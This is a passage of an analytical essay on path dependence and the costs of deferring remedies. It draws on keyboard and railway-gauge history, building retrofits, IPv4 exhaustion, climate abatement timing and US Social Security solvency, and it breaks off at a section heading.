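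The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model of adoption. People arrive one at a time and choose between two techniques, A and B. Half of them think A is better by 2 points and half think B is, and every ten earlier adopters of a technique make it worth 1 point more to everybody. At first each person chooses their favourite. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even those who preferred B do better with A, and everyone chooses A from then on. If each new arrival is equally likely to prefer A or B, regardless of who came before, one technique will gain such a lead after about 440 arrivals on average, but nobody can predict which one.

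In that version neither technique is better overall. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to each of the first ten adopters, and its value to each adopter rises by 1 with every further group of ten. B is worth 4 to each of the first ten, but its value rises by 3 with every further group. People who look only at today's values all choose A, so nobody tries B. With 100 adopters, they get a total of 1,450 from A but would have got 1,750 from B.

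Someone could steer newcomers to B by paying each just enough to make up the difference, until B is good enough to attract people without payment. The table shows the payments needed, calculated from Arthur's figures, for different numbers of people who have already chosen A.

| Already on A | Payments needed to steer the rest to B | Value to the rest if they choose A | Value to the rest if they choose B |
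|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1,450 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 120 | 1,350 | 1,440 |
| 20 | 150 | 1,240 | 1,160 |
| 50 | 260 | 850 | 500 |

At the start, payments of 90 produce a gain of 300. Moving to B is still worthwhile after ten adopters but not after twenty, because by then too few newcomers remain to make B good. Everyone who arrives after that should choose A, even if they all agree that B would have been the better start. The move to B can be deferred until about the fifteenth adopter.

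### Whether markets get stuck with the wrong thing

That conclusion assumes that nobody deliberately influences which option people adopt. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that somebody usually will, because they can profit from knowing about B. If B has an owner, the owner can sell it at a loss to early adopters and recover the money from later ones.

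Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. The first is harmless, as when a person who once happened to part their hair on the left does so for life. In the second, people regret a path because it turns out to be worse than another, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people take or keep a worse path even though someone knows of a better one, or could easily have known, and the gain from the better path would exceed all the costs of reaching it. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only this avoidable kind as a market failure, and say that nobody has convincingly documented a case.

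Their main evidence is the competition between two video cassette formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer, which mattered to people who wanted to tape a film or a football game. VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. Betamax's early lead, in a market with strong network effects, thus lasted only until a slightly better product appeared.

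The keyboard story is also weak evidence that lock-in does much harm, though it may still explain why people type on QWERTY. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of their training within ten days. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious, and that later estimates of Dvorak's advantage range from 2% to about 10%. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

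David (2000) replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined lock-in so that it would rarely occur. They required that everyone be better off switching to an alternative, even after covering the costs of the move and of getting everyone to agree to it, but people in that position would probably have switched already. David and Arthur use "lock-in" for any stable arrangement, good or bad, that people will not leave without an outside shock.

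David also objects that the cost of leaving may result from an earlier choice that people could have avoided. Programmers who stored years as two digits left their successors with the millennium bug. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) put the likely cost of fixing it at $300 billion. Repairing the old software may well have been cheaper than starting again, but David would count the repairs as a cost of the original decision rather than as ordinary investment.

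The two sides partly answer different questions. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether anyone can now do better, while David asks what losses the earlier choice has caused. Someone deciding whether to defer a remedy is in the position of the programmers, not their successors, and needs to ask David's question. But they can be blamed only for ignoring losses they could foresee, so the distinction between regret and avoidable error also matters.

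Britain's use of small, antiquated coal wagons well into the twentieth century comes closer to an avoidable error. Puffert describes research by Peter Scott, who found that larger modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the law obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the small wagons had gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the mines, and the wagons were soon replaced. The delay was expensive and the problem was visible to everyone involved, but Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the law and the ownership sooner, so Liebowitz and Margolis could still deny that the delay was avoidable.

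### Why politics may be stickier

Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy for lock-in depends on somebody who can profit from a better path. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that politics mostly lacks such people. For example, nobody can patent a better constitution or charge later generations for using it.

Pierson gives several further reasons to expect lock-in. Political action usually succeeds only if many people join in, so people back whichever party or cause they expect others to back, and established organisations keep their lead. Laws bind even those who dislike them, so a citizen usually has to live under a bad pension law, whereas a badly paid worker can look for another employer. People also acquire skills, make plans and form alliances that suit the existing rules, as they do around pension promises. Officeholders can use their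 position to change the rules in their own favour, so that a small advantage in power grows.

Mistakes are also harder to notice in government than in business, where a bad product loses money. A government may not find out for years that a policy is bad, and then may be unable to tell which part was at fault. Few rival institutions are ready to replace the government. Politicians tend to have short time horizons, and most political systems make it harder to change a rule than to leave it alone.

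Pierson cites, as evidence of persistence, Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for groups open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it at the end of the century. That fits Pierson's account, but associations may also last because people in every generation want what they offer, and the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. The study also leaves out associations that failed before becoming large.

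If Pierson is right, whether to defer depends on the measure. A good law that opponents would struggle to repeal is worth passing early. But a badly designed law would also be hard to repeal, which is a reason to learn more before legislating. The case for acting early is clearest when the effects of doing nothing are also hard to reverse, as when an industry grows up around the absence of a rule and then opposes introducing one.

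### Railway gauge

An early choice of railway track width has lasted for nearly two centuries. George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. Rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The line opened in 1830 and became a model for many others. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although Puffert reports that most engineers have favoured a broader one.

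None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, so durable equipment cannot explain why the gauge has persisted. David's other conditions can explain it, because wheels have to fit rails and railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once. A new line also gains most by matching the lines it connects to.

Stephenson's gauge has probably done little harm in itself, since engineers who would prefer a broader one do not think it worth the cost of conversion. Using several different gauges has done much more harm. By the 1870s, six were in widespread use in North America, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Many early builders planned for local traffic and did not foresee that their lines would meet. Others chose a broad gauge to make room for more powerful engines, but improvements in engine design soon removed most of that advantage.

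Some railway owners did escape lock-in. Most railways in the southern United States had rails five feet apart, and their trains could not run on northern track. Around the start of June 1886, after months of preparation, the southern companies moved one rail three inches inward on thousands of miles of line in about two days. The new gauge was within half an inch of the standard, close enough for through traffic. Puffert credits North America's rapid standardisation to growing demand for long-distance transport, the formation of large interregional companies, and cooperation between independent ones.

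Conditions in the South favoured conversion. The companies were few enough to agree on a date, each stood to gain from through traffic, and most of the country already used the standard they were joining. Narrowing a track is also easier than widening it, because the existing sleepers and tunnels are already big enough. Spain has kept its broad gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion, even though integration with the rest of Europe has made keeping it more costly. Puffert finds that wherever a region has settled on a single gauge, it has been one of the earliest gauges. Coordination has moved railways from one early gauge to another, but it has never moved a major network to the gauge that engineers would choose today.

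### What an argument from lock-in must show

People warn of lock-in on subjects ranging from pension rights to power gained through advanced AI. Such a warning counts against deferring a remedy only if it comes with an account of who will follow the early choice, why, and what will stop them from choosing something else. Page's urn models show that an early choice can become more attractive with use without locking people in.

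It also needs an estimate of the cost of leaving at several dates, including the cost of getting everyone to move together. A high cost is no reason to hurry if it will be just as high in ten years. In Arthur's example, the case for acting early is that the cost rises from 90 to 150 and the move stops being worthwhile somewhere in between. Costs can also fall. In the 1890s, it became cheaper for typewriter makers to change their keyboards, even as retraining typists became more expensive.

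Finally, there has to be a moment when people could have chosen differently using what they knew then. David (1999) asks historians to show that several paths were open at that point, and that people who had started down one would not soon have switched back to another. For a decision about the future, one would have to show that such a moment is here or coming, and that people know enough to choose well. In the dispute over keyboards, each side tried to put the burden of proof on the other. Liebowitz and Margolis presume that a market has chosen sensibly until someone shows otherwise, while David thinks strong network effects remove that presumption. Neither default is much help to someone deciding whether to wait, because either waiting or acting now could be a mistake.

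Often the mechanism of lock-in is clear and the cost of leaving is rising, but nobody yet knows which path is best. David advises keeping the options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and using the time to find out more. Somebody still has to act early to hold the market back and accept the losses from delay. Sometimes a cruder measure is enough. In 1830 nobody could have known which gauge would suit the trains of 1900, but an engineer who expected the lines to meet could still have argued that they should all use the same one.

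## Infrastructure: building in now or retrofitting later

Railway companies could match a neighbour's gauge far more cheaply before they laid their track than afterwards. Builders face a smaller version of this choice while a wall is still open or a foundation has not been poured. They can include something the building may need one day, or leave a later owner to retrofit it by adding it to the finished structure. Retrofitting usually costs more, but the owner avoids the expense if the need never arises.

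### The retrofit rule

Let the cost of building the feature in be 1. Leaving it out costs nothing today, but there is a probability p that somebody will need the feature after T years and pay R times as much for it. The expected bill is p × R. At a discount rate of r, its present value is that figure times e^(−rT), which at low rates is almost the same as dividing by (1 + r)^T, as for the roof. So it pays to build in now when

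p × R × e^(−rT) > 1

In this example, a retrofit costs five times as much as building in, the chance of needing it is 40%, and the discount rate is 3%. If the need would arise in 20 years, the product is 0.4 × 5 × 0.549 = 1.10, so the owner should build in. If it would arise in 30 years, the product is 0.81, so the owner should wait. The two choices have the same expected cost at about 23 years. The table shows the probability of need above which building in is cheaper, at the same 3% discount rate.

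| Cost of retrofit | Need arises in 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times building in | 45% | 61% | 82% |
| 5 times | 27% | 36% | 49% |
| 10 times | 13% | 18% | 25% |

The rule counts only the two bills and ignores the harm people suffer before the retrofit and the disruption while builders work around them. In the 30-year example, building in becomes the better choice if the need would bring harm and disruption with a present value of only 0.47.

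It also assumes that somebody does the retrofit. If a quarter of owners never do, expected spending in the 20-year example falls from 1.10 to 0.82, and waiting looks cheaper than building in. But those owners still lack the feature, and if it was worth its price to them, they have lost more than they saved. If a feature is worth only three times what it costs to build in, however, a sensible owner will refuse to pay five times that cost to retrofit it, so 3 should replace R in the formula. The product is then 0.66, and the builder should leave the feature out.

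R can also change over time. If it grows at a rate g, the last factor becomes e^((g − r)T). With R starting at 5 and growing by 5% a year, the product is 2.98 at 20 years and 3.64 at 30, so the case for building in gets stronger as the need gets more distant. R grows roughly this way when other people build on the original choice. If the retrofit instead gets 1% cheaper each year, the product at 20 years is 0.90 and waiting is better.

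### Heat pumps in new houses

British builders faced this decision over heating. *The costs and benefits of tighter standards for new buildings* (2019), which Currie & Brown and AECOM wrote for the government's climate advisers, used standard designs for houses and two kinds of office. For each, it compared the cost of building to a higher standard from the start with the cost of building to the legal minimum and upgrading later.

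In one study's cost models, retrofitting a heat pump to a gas-heated semi-detached house cost about £9,000, more than three times as much as including one from the start. Adding better insulation, windows and airtightness brought the retrofit to between £16,000 and £25,000 or more, up to five times the cost of building to the same standard. For offices, retrofitting cost about 3 to 10 times as much as building to the standard from the start, but the study included only two offices, which by its own account cannot represent all non-domestic buildings.

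With a multiple of three and a retrofit after ten years, the threshold in the table is 45%. The chance of needing the heat pump was well above that, because Britain already had a legal target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050 and the advisers had concluded that heating would have to become almost carbon-free. A house that started with gas and switched after ten years would also emit more than three times as much carbon over 60 years as one with a heat pump throughout.

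A builder who is unsure can pay for just what would make a later retrofit easier, such as stronger foundations, an empty cable duct or spare space in a plant room. For the same reason, planners along the Thames reserve land for future flood defences. Heat pumps run at lower temperatures than gas boilers, so retrofitting one often requires new radiators and pipes. Currie & Brown and AECOM estimated that suitable radiators and hot water tanks would add £150–500 to the cost of a new house and save £1,500–5,500 later.

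For the semi-detached house, the saving was £2,700, or about £2,000 in present value if the retrofit happens in ten years. At that value, even if the provision costs £500, it is worth buying when the chance of a retrofit is more than 25%. It is a cheap way to keep the first condition true, but it does little for the fourth, because somebody still has to install the heat pump.

The person who decides whether to install something during construction often doesn't pay to retrofit it later. A developer who leaves out a heat pump saves money, and someone else pays for the retrofit. Earthquake protection has the same problem. *A Framework to Evaluate the Cost-Effectiveness of Recovery-Based Design* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that a panel of experts assigned developers only 2% of the property losses that stronger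 buildings would avoid. This split between who decides and who pays is a large part of the case for building codes.

### Strengthening buildings against earthquakes

Making a new building stronger adds little to its cost. The US National Institute of Building Sciences, whose work Fung and colleagues summarise, assumed that making a building 50% stronger and stiffer adds 1% to its construction cost. It modelled earthquake losses across the 48 contiguous states and found that, compared with codes of the 1990s, the 2018 code's benefits were about three times its costs. In a separate study of a two-storey concrete office, meeting the 2012 code instead of the 1999 one added 0.7% to the cost of the building, close to the assumed 1%, and cut expected yearly losses by 40%.

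Adding strength later can cost much more than building it in. Engineers estimated the construction cost of strengthening four wooden apartment buildings with weak ground floors in San Francisco at $9,000 to $19,000 per apartment. In 2017 the city of Santa Monica estimated $50 to $100 per square foot for old concrete and steel buildings. If such a building would cost $500 per square foot new, and building in the strength would add 1%, or $5, the retrofit would cost 10 to 20 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the two sums don't buy the same amount of strength.

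Whether a retrofit pays depends heavily on where the building is. For unreinforced brick and stone buildings, the studies in the same review found that retrofitting did not pay in Seattle, paid in Portland at a 2% discount rate, and paid in Victoria, British Columbia, only for partial strengthening. Beca's *Economic Analysis of New Zealand’s Earthquake-Prone Buildings* (2025) found as much variation within one country. Beca, an engineering firm, sorted the buildings that six towns and cities had listed as earthquake-prone into ten types, designed and priced a retrofit for each type, and modelled the deaths, injuries, damage and lost business it would prevent. Bringing a building in Wellington up to 34% of the standard for new buildings, the legal threshold, cost NZ$700 to NZ$3,000 per square metre. For unreinforced masonry, the benefits were about five times the costs everywhere except Auckland,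 where earthquakes are rarer and the costs exceeded the benefits.

### How many owners did the work

Several Californian cities have ordered owners to strengthen "soft-storey" buildings, wooden apartment blocks whose ground floors are too weak or flexible, often because of open parking spaces. Saiyed (2025) collected the results in *Summary of Relevant Progress at the Local Level*, a draft memorandum for the city of Palo Alto. The table also includes the latest count from Culver City's *Seismic Retrofit Program*.

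| City and buildings | Rule | Share completed or compliant |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, about 4,900 soft-storey | Compulsory | 94% (2025) |
| Berkeley, about 400 soft-storey | Compulsory | 77% (2021) |
| Los Angeles, 12,347 soft-storey | Compulsory | 76% (2024) |
| Alameda, about 209 soft-storey | Compulsory inspection, voluntary retrofit | about 70% |
| Santa Monica, nearly 2,000 of five types | Compulsory | 56% (2023) |
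| Culver City, 394 soft-storey, leaving out exempt ones | City programme | 15% (January 2026) |
| Berkeley, 750 concrete and similar | Voluntary, with grants of up to 40% | 1.5% |

The programmes started in different years, so the percentages don't rank the cities fairly. Saiyed concludes that voluntary schemes do much worse than compulsory ones. That matches the results for Berkeley's concrete buildings, where 41 owners applied for a grant and 11 did the work. Alameda fits less well, because it never required a retrofit yet did almost as well as Los Angeles. But it required owners to tell tenants about the weakness, and promised those who retrofitted a 15-year exemption from any future mandate.

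In Los Angeles, 95% of owners had submitted retrofit plans by February 2024 and 89% had permits, but only 76% had finished the work, according to the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024). The last figure may be a little low. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024) reported complaints from several owners that the city's records still showed their strengthened buildings as unstrengthened.

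Mountain View counted 488 possible soft-storey buildings in 2018, and its council signalled support for compulsory retrofits in 2019, but the city still had no ordinance in January 2025. San José passed one in 2024, then postponed it until April 2026, largely because the state had lost a federal grant that would have helped owners pay. Los Angeles gives owners of its old concrete buildings 25 years from notice to finish retrofitting, and an earthquake could strike at any time in those years.

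New Zealand required owners nationwide to strengthen or demolish earthquake-prone buildings, but has since retreated. RNZ (2025) reported in September 2025 that of more than 8,000 buildings below the 34% threshold, nearly 6,000 still needed strengthening or demolition, so owners had dealt with only about a quarter. The government had already extended the deadlines by four years. MBIE's *Earthquake-prone building system and seismic risk management review* (2025), by the ministry responsible for building rules, doubted that further extensions would help, because many owners could not raise the money or would never recover it. It recommended keeping the obligation only for the most dangerous concrete and masonry buildings, which would save owners about NZ$5.3 billion in the six places Beca studied.

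The government introduced a bill along these lines in December 2025. *New Zealand's earthquake-prone building policy* (2026) says it focuses on "a smaller subset of higher-risk buildings". Beca's figures for Auckland suggest that the old rule covered many buildings not worth strengthening. But an owner who has ignored the rule until now may never have to strengthen, while a neighbour who obeyed it promptly has paid for a retrofit that the law would no longer require. Owners who remember this will use a lower p in their calculations next time.

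### Running out of internet addresses

Retrofitting software can be as hard as retrofitting physical infrastructure if many machines have to change together. Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs a numerical address. IPv4, the version of the addressing system that engineers published in 1981, gives each address 32 binary digits, enough for about 4.3 billion addresses. Vint Cerf, one of its designers, has said that this seemed plenty for an experiment. The network's operators had only a few hundred computers to convert when they switched to IPv4 on 1 January 1983.

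By the early 1990s engineers could see that the internet's IPv4 addresses would run out. In 1995 they published a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses, but a machine that uses only IPv6 cannot talk directly to one that uses only IPv4. Early adopters therefore had to run both systems, and gained little until others followed. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. In 2025, about half of Google's users reached it over IPv6.

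The delay did less harm than many engineers had feared because they found a substitute in address sharing. Home routers let a whole household use one address, and mobile networks share addresses among thousands of customers. Sharing makes some services harder to run and adds equipment to maintain. Addresses also cost money now. Amazon's cloud business has charged half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address since February 2024, or about $44 a year. The switch took so long because these problems were bearable.

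The two-digit years behind the millennium bug were a similar problem, but they had a deadline at the end of 1999, whereas IPv4 has never had a date on which it stops working. A company that fixed its own software also got most of the benefit whether or not others fixed theirs. Organisations made most of the repairs in time.

### The climate timing debate

In the 1990s climate economists had the same argument about the whole energy system. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published emission paths that would stabilise atmospheric carbon dioxide at various levels, all of which fell below the usual forecast almost at once. In *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) drew paths that reached the same levels but stayed close to the forecast for some years and then fell faster.

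They argued that the later paths were cheaper. Money that a society does not spend on cuts now can earn a return until it is needed. Power stations and factories last for decades, so replacing them when they wear out costs less than scrapping them early, and technology will have improved by then. And because oceans and forests absorb some of the gas over time, a society that emits more of its total early can emit slightly more altogether. In the retrofit rule's terms, R was falling and T was long. But they still wanted research to begin at once, and they pointed out that even on the later paths new equipment would have to be cleaner than it would otherwise have been.

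Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, replied that the models behind this advice let economies change direction too easily. In their own model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to

x² + D²A²

where x is the share of emissions that society has cut, A is how much that share changed during the year, and D is the number of years that the energy system typically takes to change. (The full formula also makes cuts 1% cheaper each year.) Society pays the first term for as long as the cut lasts, and the second only while it is changing. Making the same change twice as fast quadruples the second term for half as many years, so it doubles the total cost of the change.

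In existing models, D was effectively about 20 years, which is reasonable for cars and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues also tried 50 years, because buildings and roads last longer, and because new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their potential. They then calculated how much delaying the start from 1997 to 2020 would add to the total discounted cost of staying below each of two carbon dioxide ceilings, measured in parts per million (ppm).

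| Ceiling | Inertia (D) | Extra cost at 3% discount rate | Extra cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 50 years | 70% | 72% |
| 450 ppm | 20 years | 25% | 32% |
| 550 ppm | 50 years | 10% | 8% |
| 550 ppm | 20 years | 3% | 2% |

The concentration ceiling matters most here, followed by inertia. The discount rate, which economists argue about so much, hardly matters. Wigley and colleagues were right that waiting was cheap if 550 ppm was safe, but not if the limit was 450 ppm.

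Nobody knew in 1997 what the limit was, so Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed that it was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm, and that people would find out in 2020. The best cut by 2020 was then 9–14%, compared with 3–7% if everyone had known from the start that it was 550. The best cut was larger under uncertainty because a late rush to meet the lowest limit would cost more than some early cuts that proved unnecessary. Expecting to learn the limit was therefore no reason to cut less in this case, and if people would find out only in 2035, the best cut by 2020 rose to 21%.

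Part of that result comes from treating each ceiling as unbreakable. The model doesn't include damage from warming, so if the limit turns out to be 450 ppm, society has to meet it whatever the cost. If society could go a little over the limit and accept the damage, the case for early cuts would be weaker, though the point about inertia would still hold.

*When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) examines which emissions cuts to make first. If a society can choose each year's cuts afresh, it should start with the cheapest. But most cuts come from equipment that takes time to build and then lasts for decades. For example, a country might have 30 years to eliminate its emissions, and need 10 years to fit heat pumps everywhere but 25 to build its railways. It would have to start on the railways within five years, even if heat pumps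 save carbon more cheaply.

In their model a planner must keep total emissions within a fixed budget. The planner chooses how much clean equipment to install each year, and faster installation costs more per unit because skilled workers and factories are scarce. To compare options, divide the extra cost of the equipment by the emissions it will avoid, discounting later ones. For instance, an electric car that costs $7,000 more than a petrol car and saves 1.43 tonnes a year comes out at about $730 a tonne. The best plan satisfies

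cost per tonne = carbon price + yearly rise in the cost of installing one more unit

The last term is positive early in a long transition, while installation is still speeding up. Spending more than the carbon price is worthwhile then, because equipment installed today leaves less to install in the later rush. The effect is largest in sectors that have the most emissions to cut or the most expensive equipment. In one simulation, it was better to spend $25 to save a tonne of emissions in industry than $15 in buildings.

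Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared this with a conventional model that had the same carbon budget, the same total cost and a nearly identical carbon price. In the conventional model, first-year spending was $100 billion and emissions fell by 12 billion tonnes, about 40% of the world total, a cut no real economy could make. In theirs, first-year spending was $300 billion and emissions fell by less than one billion tonnes. A government that judged the first year by tonnes saved per dollar would think the better plan had failed.

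The simulation covers only seven sectors from 2007 to 2030, and is meant to compare methods, not to recommend a budget. The planner also knows for certain that every sector must reach zero emissions, so p is 1. If a cheaper route might appear, or the target might change, early spending on the most expensive sectors is riskier. But the result doesn't depend on technology improving with use, which is the more familiar argument for starting early. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong had earlier found, in *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints*, that differences in inertia between sectors mattered most if society delayed for 20 years or underestimated the growth of transport.

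The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In 1997, neither wanted to scrap working power stations, and both wanted owners to build cleaner ones the next time they had to build. The argument for waiting until equipment wears out depends on replacing it with something cleaner.

### Carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh, a management scholar, introduced the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 to describe how fossil-fuel equipment and the companies, skills and rules around it sustain one another. The equipment is the easiest part to measure. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if owners ran them for their normal lifespans.

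The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, calculated in its 2025 budget that the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. That is about four years of emissions at the current rate. For 2°C, the figure was 1,055 billion. The estimate of 658 billion is several years old, and owners have since emitted part of that amount and built more equipment. Even so, the comparison suggests that waiting for equipment to wear out is no longer compatible with 1.5°C, though it may still be compatible with 2°C if nearly all the replacements are clean.

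Clean replacements have become much cheaper, as Wigley and colleagues expected. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported in 2025 that 91% of the renewable power projects completed in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than new fossil-fuel plants would have. Manufacturers learned to make cheap solar panels by making a great many of them, at first for customers in countries such as Germany, where the government subsidised panels that were still expensive. Countries that waited got lower prices partly because others had bought early.

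The lock-in has persisted despite low prices. Old plants can keep running for decades, especially where the law exempts them from newer standards, and some governments still want coal for security of supply. China started building 94.5 gigawatts of coal power in 2024, the most in nearly a decade, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor. If those plants take three years to build and run for 40, they will close around 2067. The Chinese government has promised carbon neutrality before 2060, so their owners will have to close them early, run them much less, or retrofit them to capture the carbon.

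## Pensions: what delay costs and who comes to depend on it

Closing a coal plant early costs its owners money, but cutting pensions takes income from retirees, most of whom cannot return to work. A government therefore has good reason to give long notice of pension cuts, and it usually can, because everyone who will retire in 2050 has already been born.

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means that the government spends this year's contributions from workers on this year's pensions. The contribution rate it needs is

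pensioners per worker × (average pension / average taxable earnings)

US Social Security, which pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits, had 38 beneficiaries per 100 workers in 2025. The average benefit was about 40% of average taxable earnings, so the programme cost about 15.2% of taxable payroll (the total earnings subject to its tax). The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects 54 beneficiaries per 100 workers by 2085. If the average benefit were still 40% of earnings, the programme would then cost 21.6% of taxable payroll, though the trustees expect 20.45%. The payroll tax is 12.4%, split equally between worker and employer. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, points out that the ratio of beneficiaries to workers is rising mainly because the average number of children per woman fell from 3.2 in 1964 to 1.8 by 1974.

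### From surplus to deficit

At the start of 1983, Social Security's retirement fund was months from running out. That April, Congress raised taxes quickly, trimmed some benefits, and scheduled an increase in the retirement age from 65 to 67 that would begin only in 2000. The trustees then projected a 75-year surplus of 0.02% of taxable payroll. For decades the programme collected more than it spent and lent the difference to the Treasury. Its reserves peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020 and have shrunk since.

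In 2025 Social Security's trustees projected a 75-year deficit of 3.82% of taxable payroll, and in 2026 they raised the projection to 4.42%. Congress would have to raise the payroll tax by 4.42 percentage points immediately to pay all scheduled benefits until 2100 and have a year's reserve left. Otherwise, the retirement fund will run out in late 2032, when its income will cover 78% of scheduled benefits. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds share their money, they would last until 2034, and income would then cover 83% of costs.

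### What eight more years would cost

The trustees also calculate what it would take to stay solvent until 2100, without the final reserve, if Congress acted now or waited until the combined funds ran out. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) gives the results:

| Remedy | In 2026 | In 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the payroll tax by | 4.25 points | 4.90 points |
| Or cut all benefits by | 25.2% | 28.5% |

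For someone who earns $60,000, the tax rise would be $2,550 a year if Congress acts now and $2,940 a year if it waits until 2034. These figures include the employer's half, which most economists think workers pay through lower wages. Waiting would therefore save this worker $2,550 a year before 2034 and cost an extra $390 a year from then on. The next table shows the total extra tax until age 67, leaving out interest and wage growth.

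| Age in 2026 | Extra tax if Congress acts in 2026 | If it acts in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | $20,400 | $0 |
| 40 | $68,850 | $55,860 |
| 20, already working | $119,850 | $114,660 |
| 14, starts work in 2034 | $114,750 | $132,300 |

On these figures, everyone who now has a job pays less if Congress waits. Waiting saves them $20,400, which an extra $390 a year would take 52 years to use up, and few people work that long. Children and people not yet born, who cannot vote, lose from the delay.

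A benefit cut would take $6,048 a year from a $24,000 annual pension if made now, or $6,840 if made in 2034. Today's pensioners would gain from the delay because they would get eight more years of full payments. A worker of 59 who retires in 2034 would lose an extra $792 a year for life.

Delay mostly shifts the tax burden from some people to others, because the two tax rises bring in about the same amount in present value. It also does some economic damage. Taxes discourage work, and Auerbach (2014), in *Fiscal Uncertainty and How to Deal with It*, gives the standard rule that this damage rises with roughly the square of the tax rate, so a steady rate does less damage than a low one followed by a high one. But when the rule is applied to the payroll tax alone, waiting until 2034 increases the damage over the whole period by only about 1%.

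A more serious consequence of delay is that some remedies stop being available. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), Congress could restore solvency today by cutting benefits 30% for new claimants only. By 2034, even paying new claimants nothing would not be enough. Taxing earnings above the current ceiling of $184,500 would once have closed the whole gap but would now close only about half. The first condition for deferral, that the remedy stays available at a bearable cost, therefore holds for a general tax rise but fails for reforms that would spare people already retired.

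### How much of the deficit comes from waiting

The immediate tax rise needed for solvency went from 3.65 percentage points in the 2025 report to 4.25 in the 2026 report. Most of that increase came from causes other than the year's delay. If only the date had changed, the 75-year deficit would have grown from 3.82% to 3.89%. *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) divides each year's change in the deficit into six causes. In the table, positive numbers are increases in the deficit.

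| Cause | 1983 to 2026, points | 2025 to 2026, points |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the 75-year period forward | 2.51 | 0.07 |
| Economic data and assumptions | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Fertility, immigration and mortality | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Disability | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Laws and regulations | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Methods and programme data | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 4.44 | 0.60 |

The largest change in the past year was to the fertility assumption. The trustees now assume that women will eventually have 1.75 children on average, down from 1.9, which together with recent birth figures added 0.35 points to the shortfall. Lower immigration added 0.18, and higher expected death rates took off 0.09. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 added 0.16 because pensioners will pay less income tax on their benefits, and some of that tax goes to Social Security.

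Demographic surprises had almost cancelled out until then, adding only about 0.07 points between 1983 and 2025. The ageing of the population was largely expected. The trustees may have more bad news to report. Munnell notes that the current birth rate is 1.59 and that the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.53 from 2035. She is also unpersuaded by the assumptions of higher productivity growth and higher death rates, both of which made this year's deficit look smaller.

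The largest item since 1983, at 56% of the total, comes from moving the period forward. In 1983 the 75 years ended in 2057. Congress had balanced them by running surpluses early and deficits late, so each new report drops a good year and adds a bad one. This would have happened even if every forecast had been right. It isn't bad news, and only part of it is the price of delay, because much of it was a known problem that lay beyond the end of the calculation. Congress could repeat the mistake by closing exactly the present 75-year gap, since a deficit would reappear in the following year's report. (The trustees also changed how they calculate the balance in 1988 and 1991, so comparisons with 1983 are not exact.)

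Comparing two starting dates within the same report better isolates the cost of waiting. In the 2026 report, eight years' delay adds 0.65 points to the necessary tax rise, or about 0.08 points a year. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, bad news increased the tax rise needed in 2034 from 4.27 to 4.90 points, about as much as eight years of waiting will add.

Congress has made the problem worse during the delay. New laws added 0.16 percentage points to the deficit in the 2025 report and another 0.16 in the 2026 report. Before that, all the laws and regulations since 1983 had together reduced the deficit slightly.

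### Promises that mature

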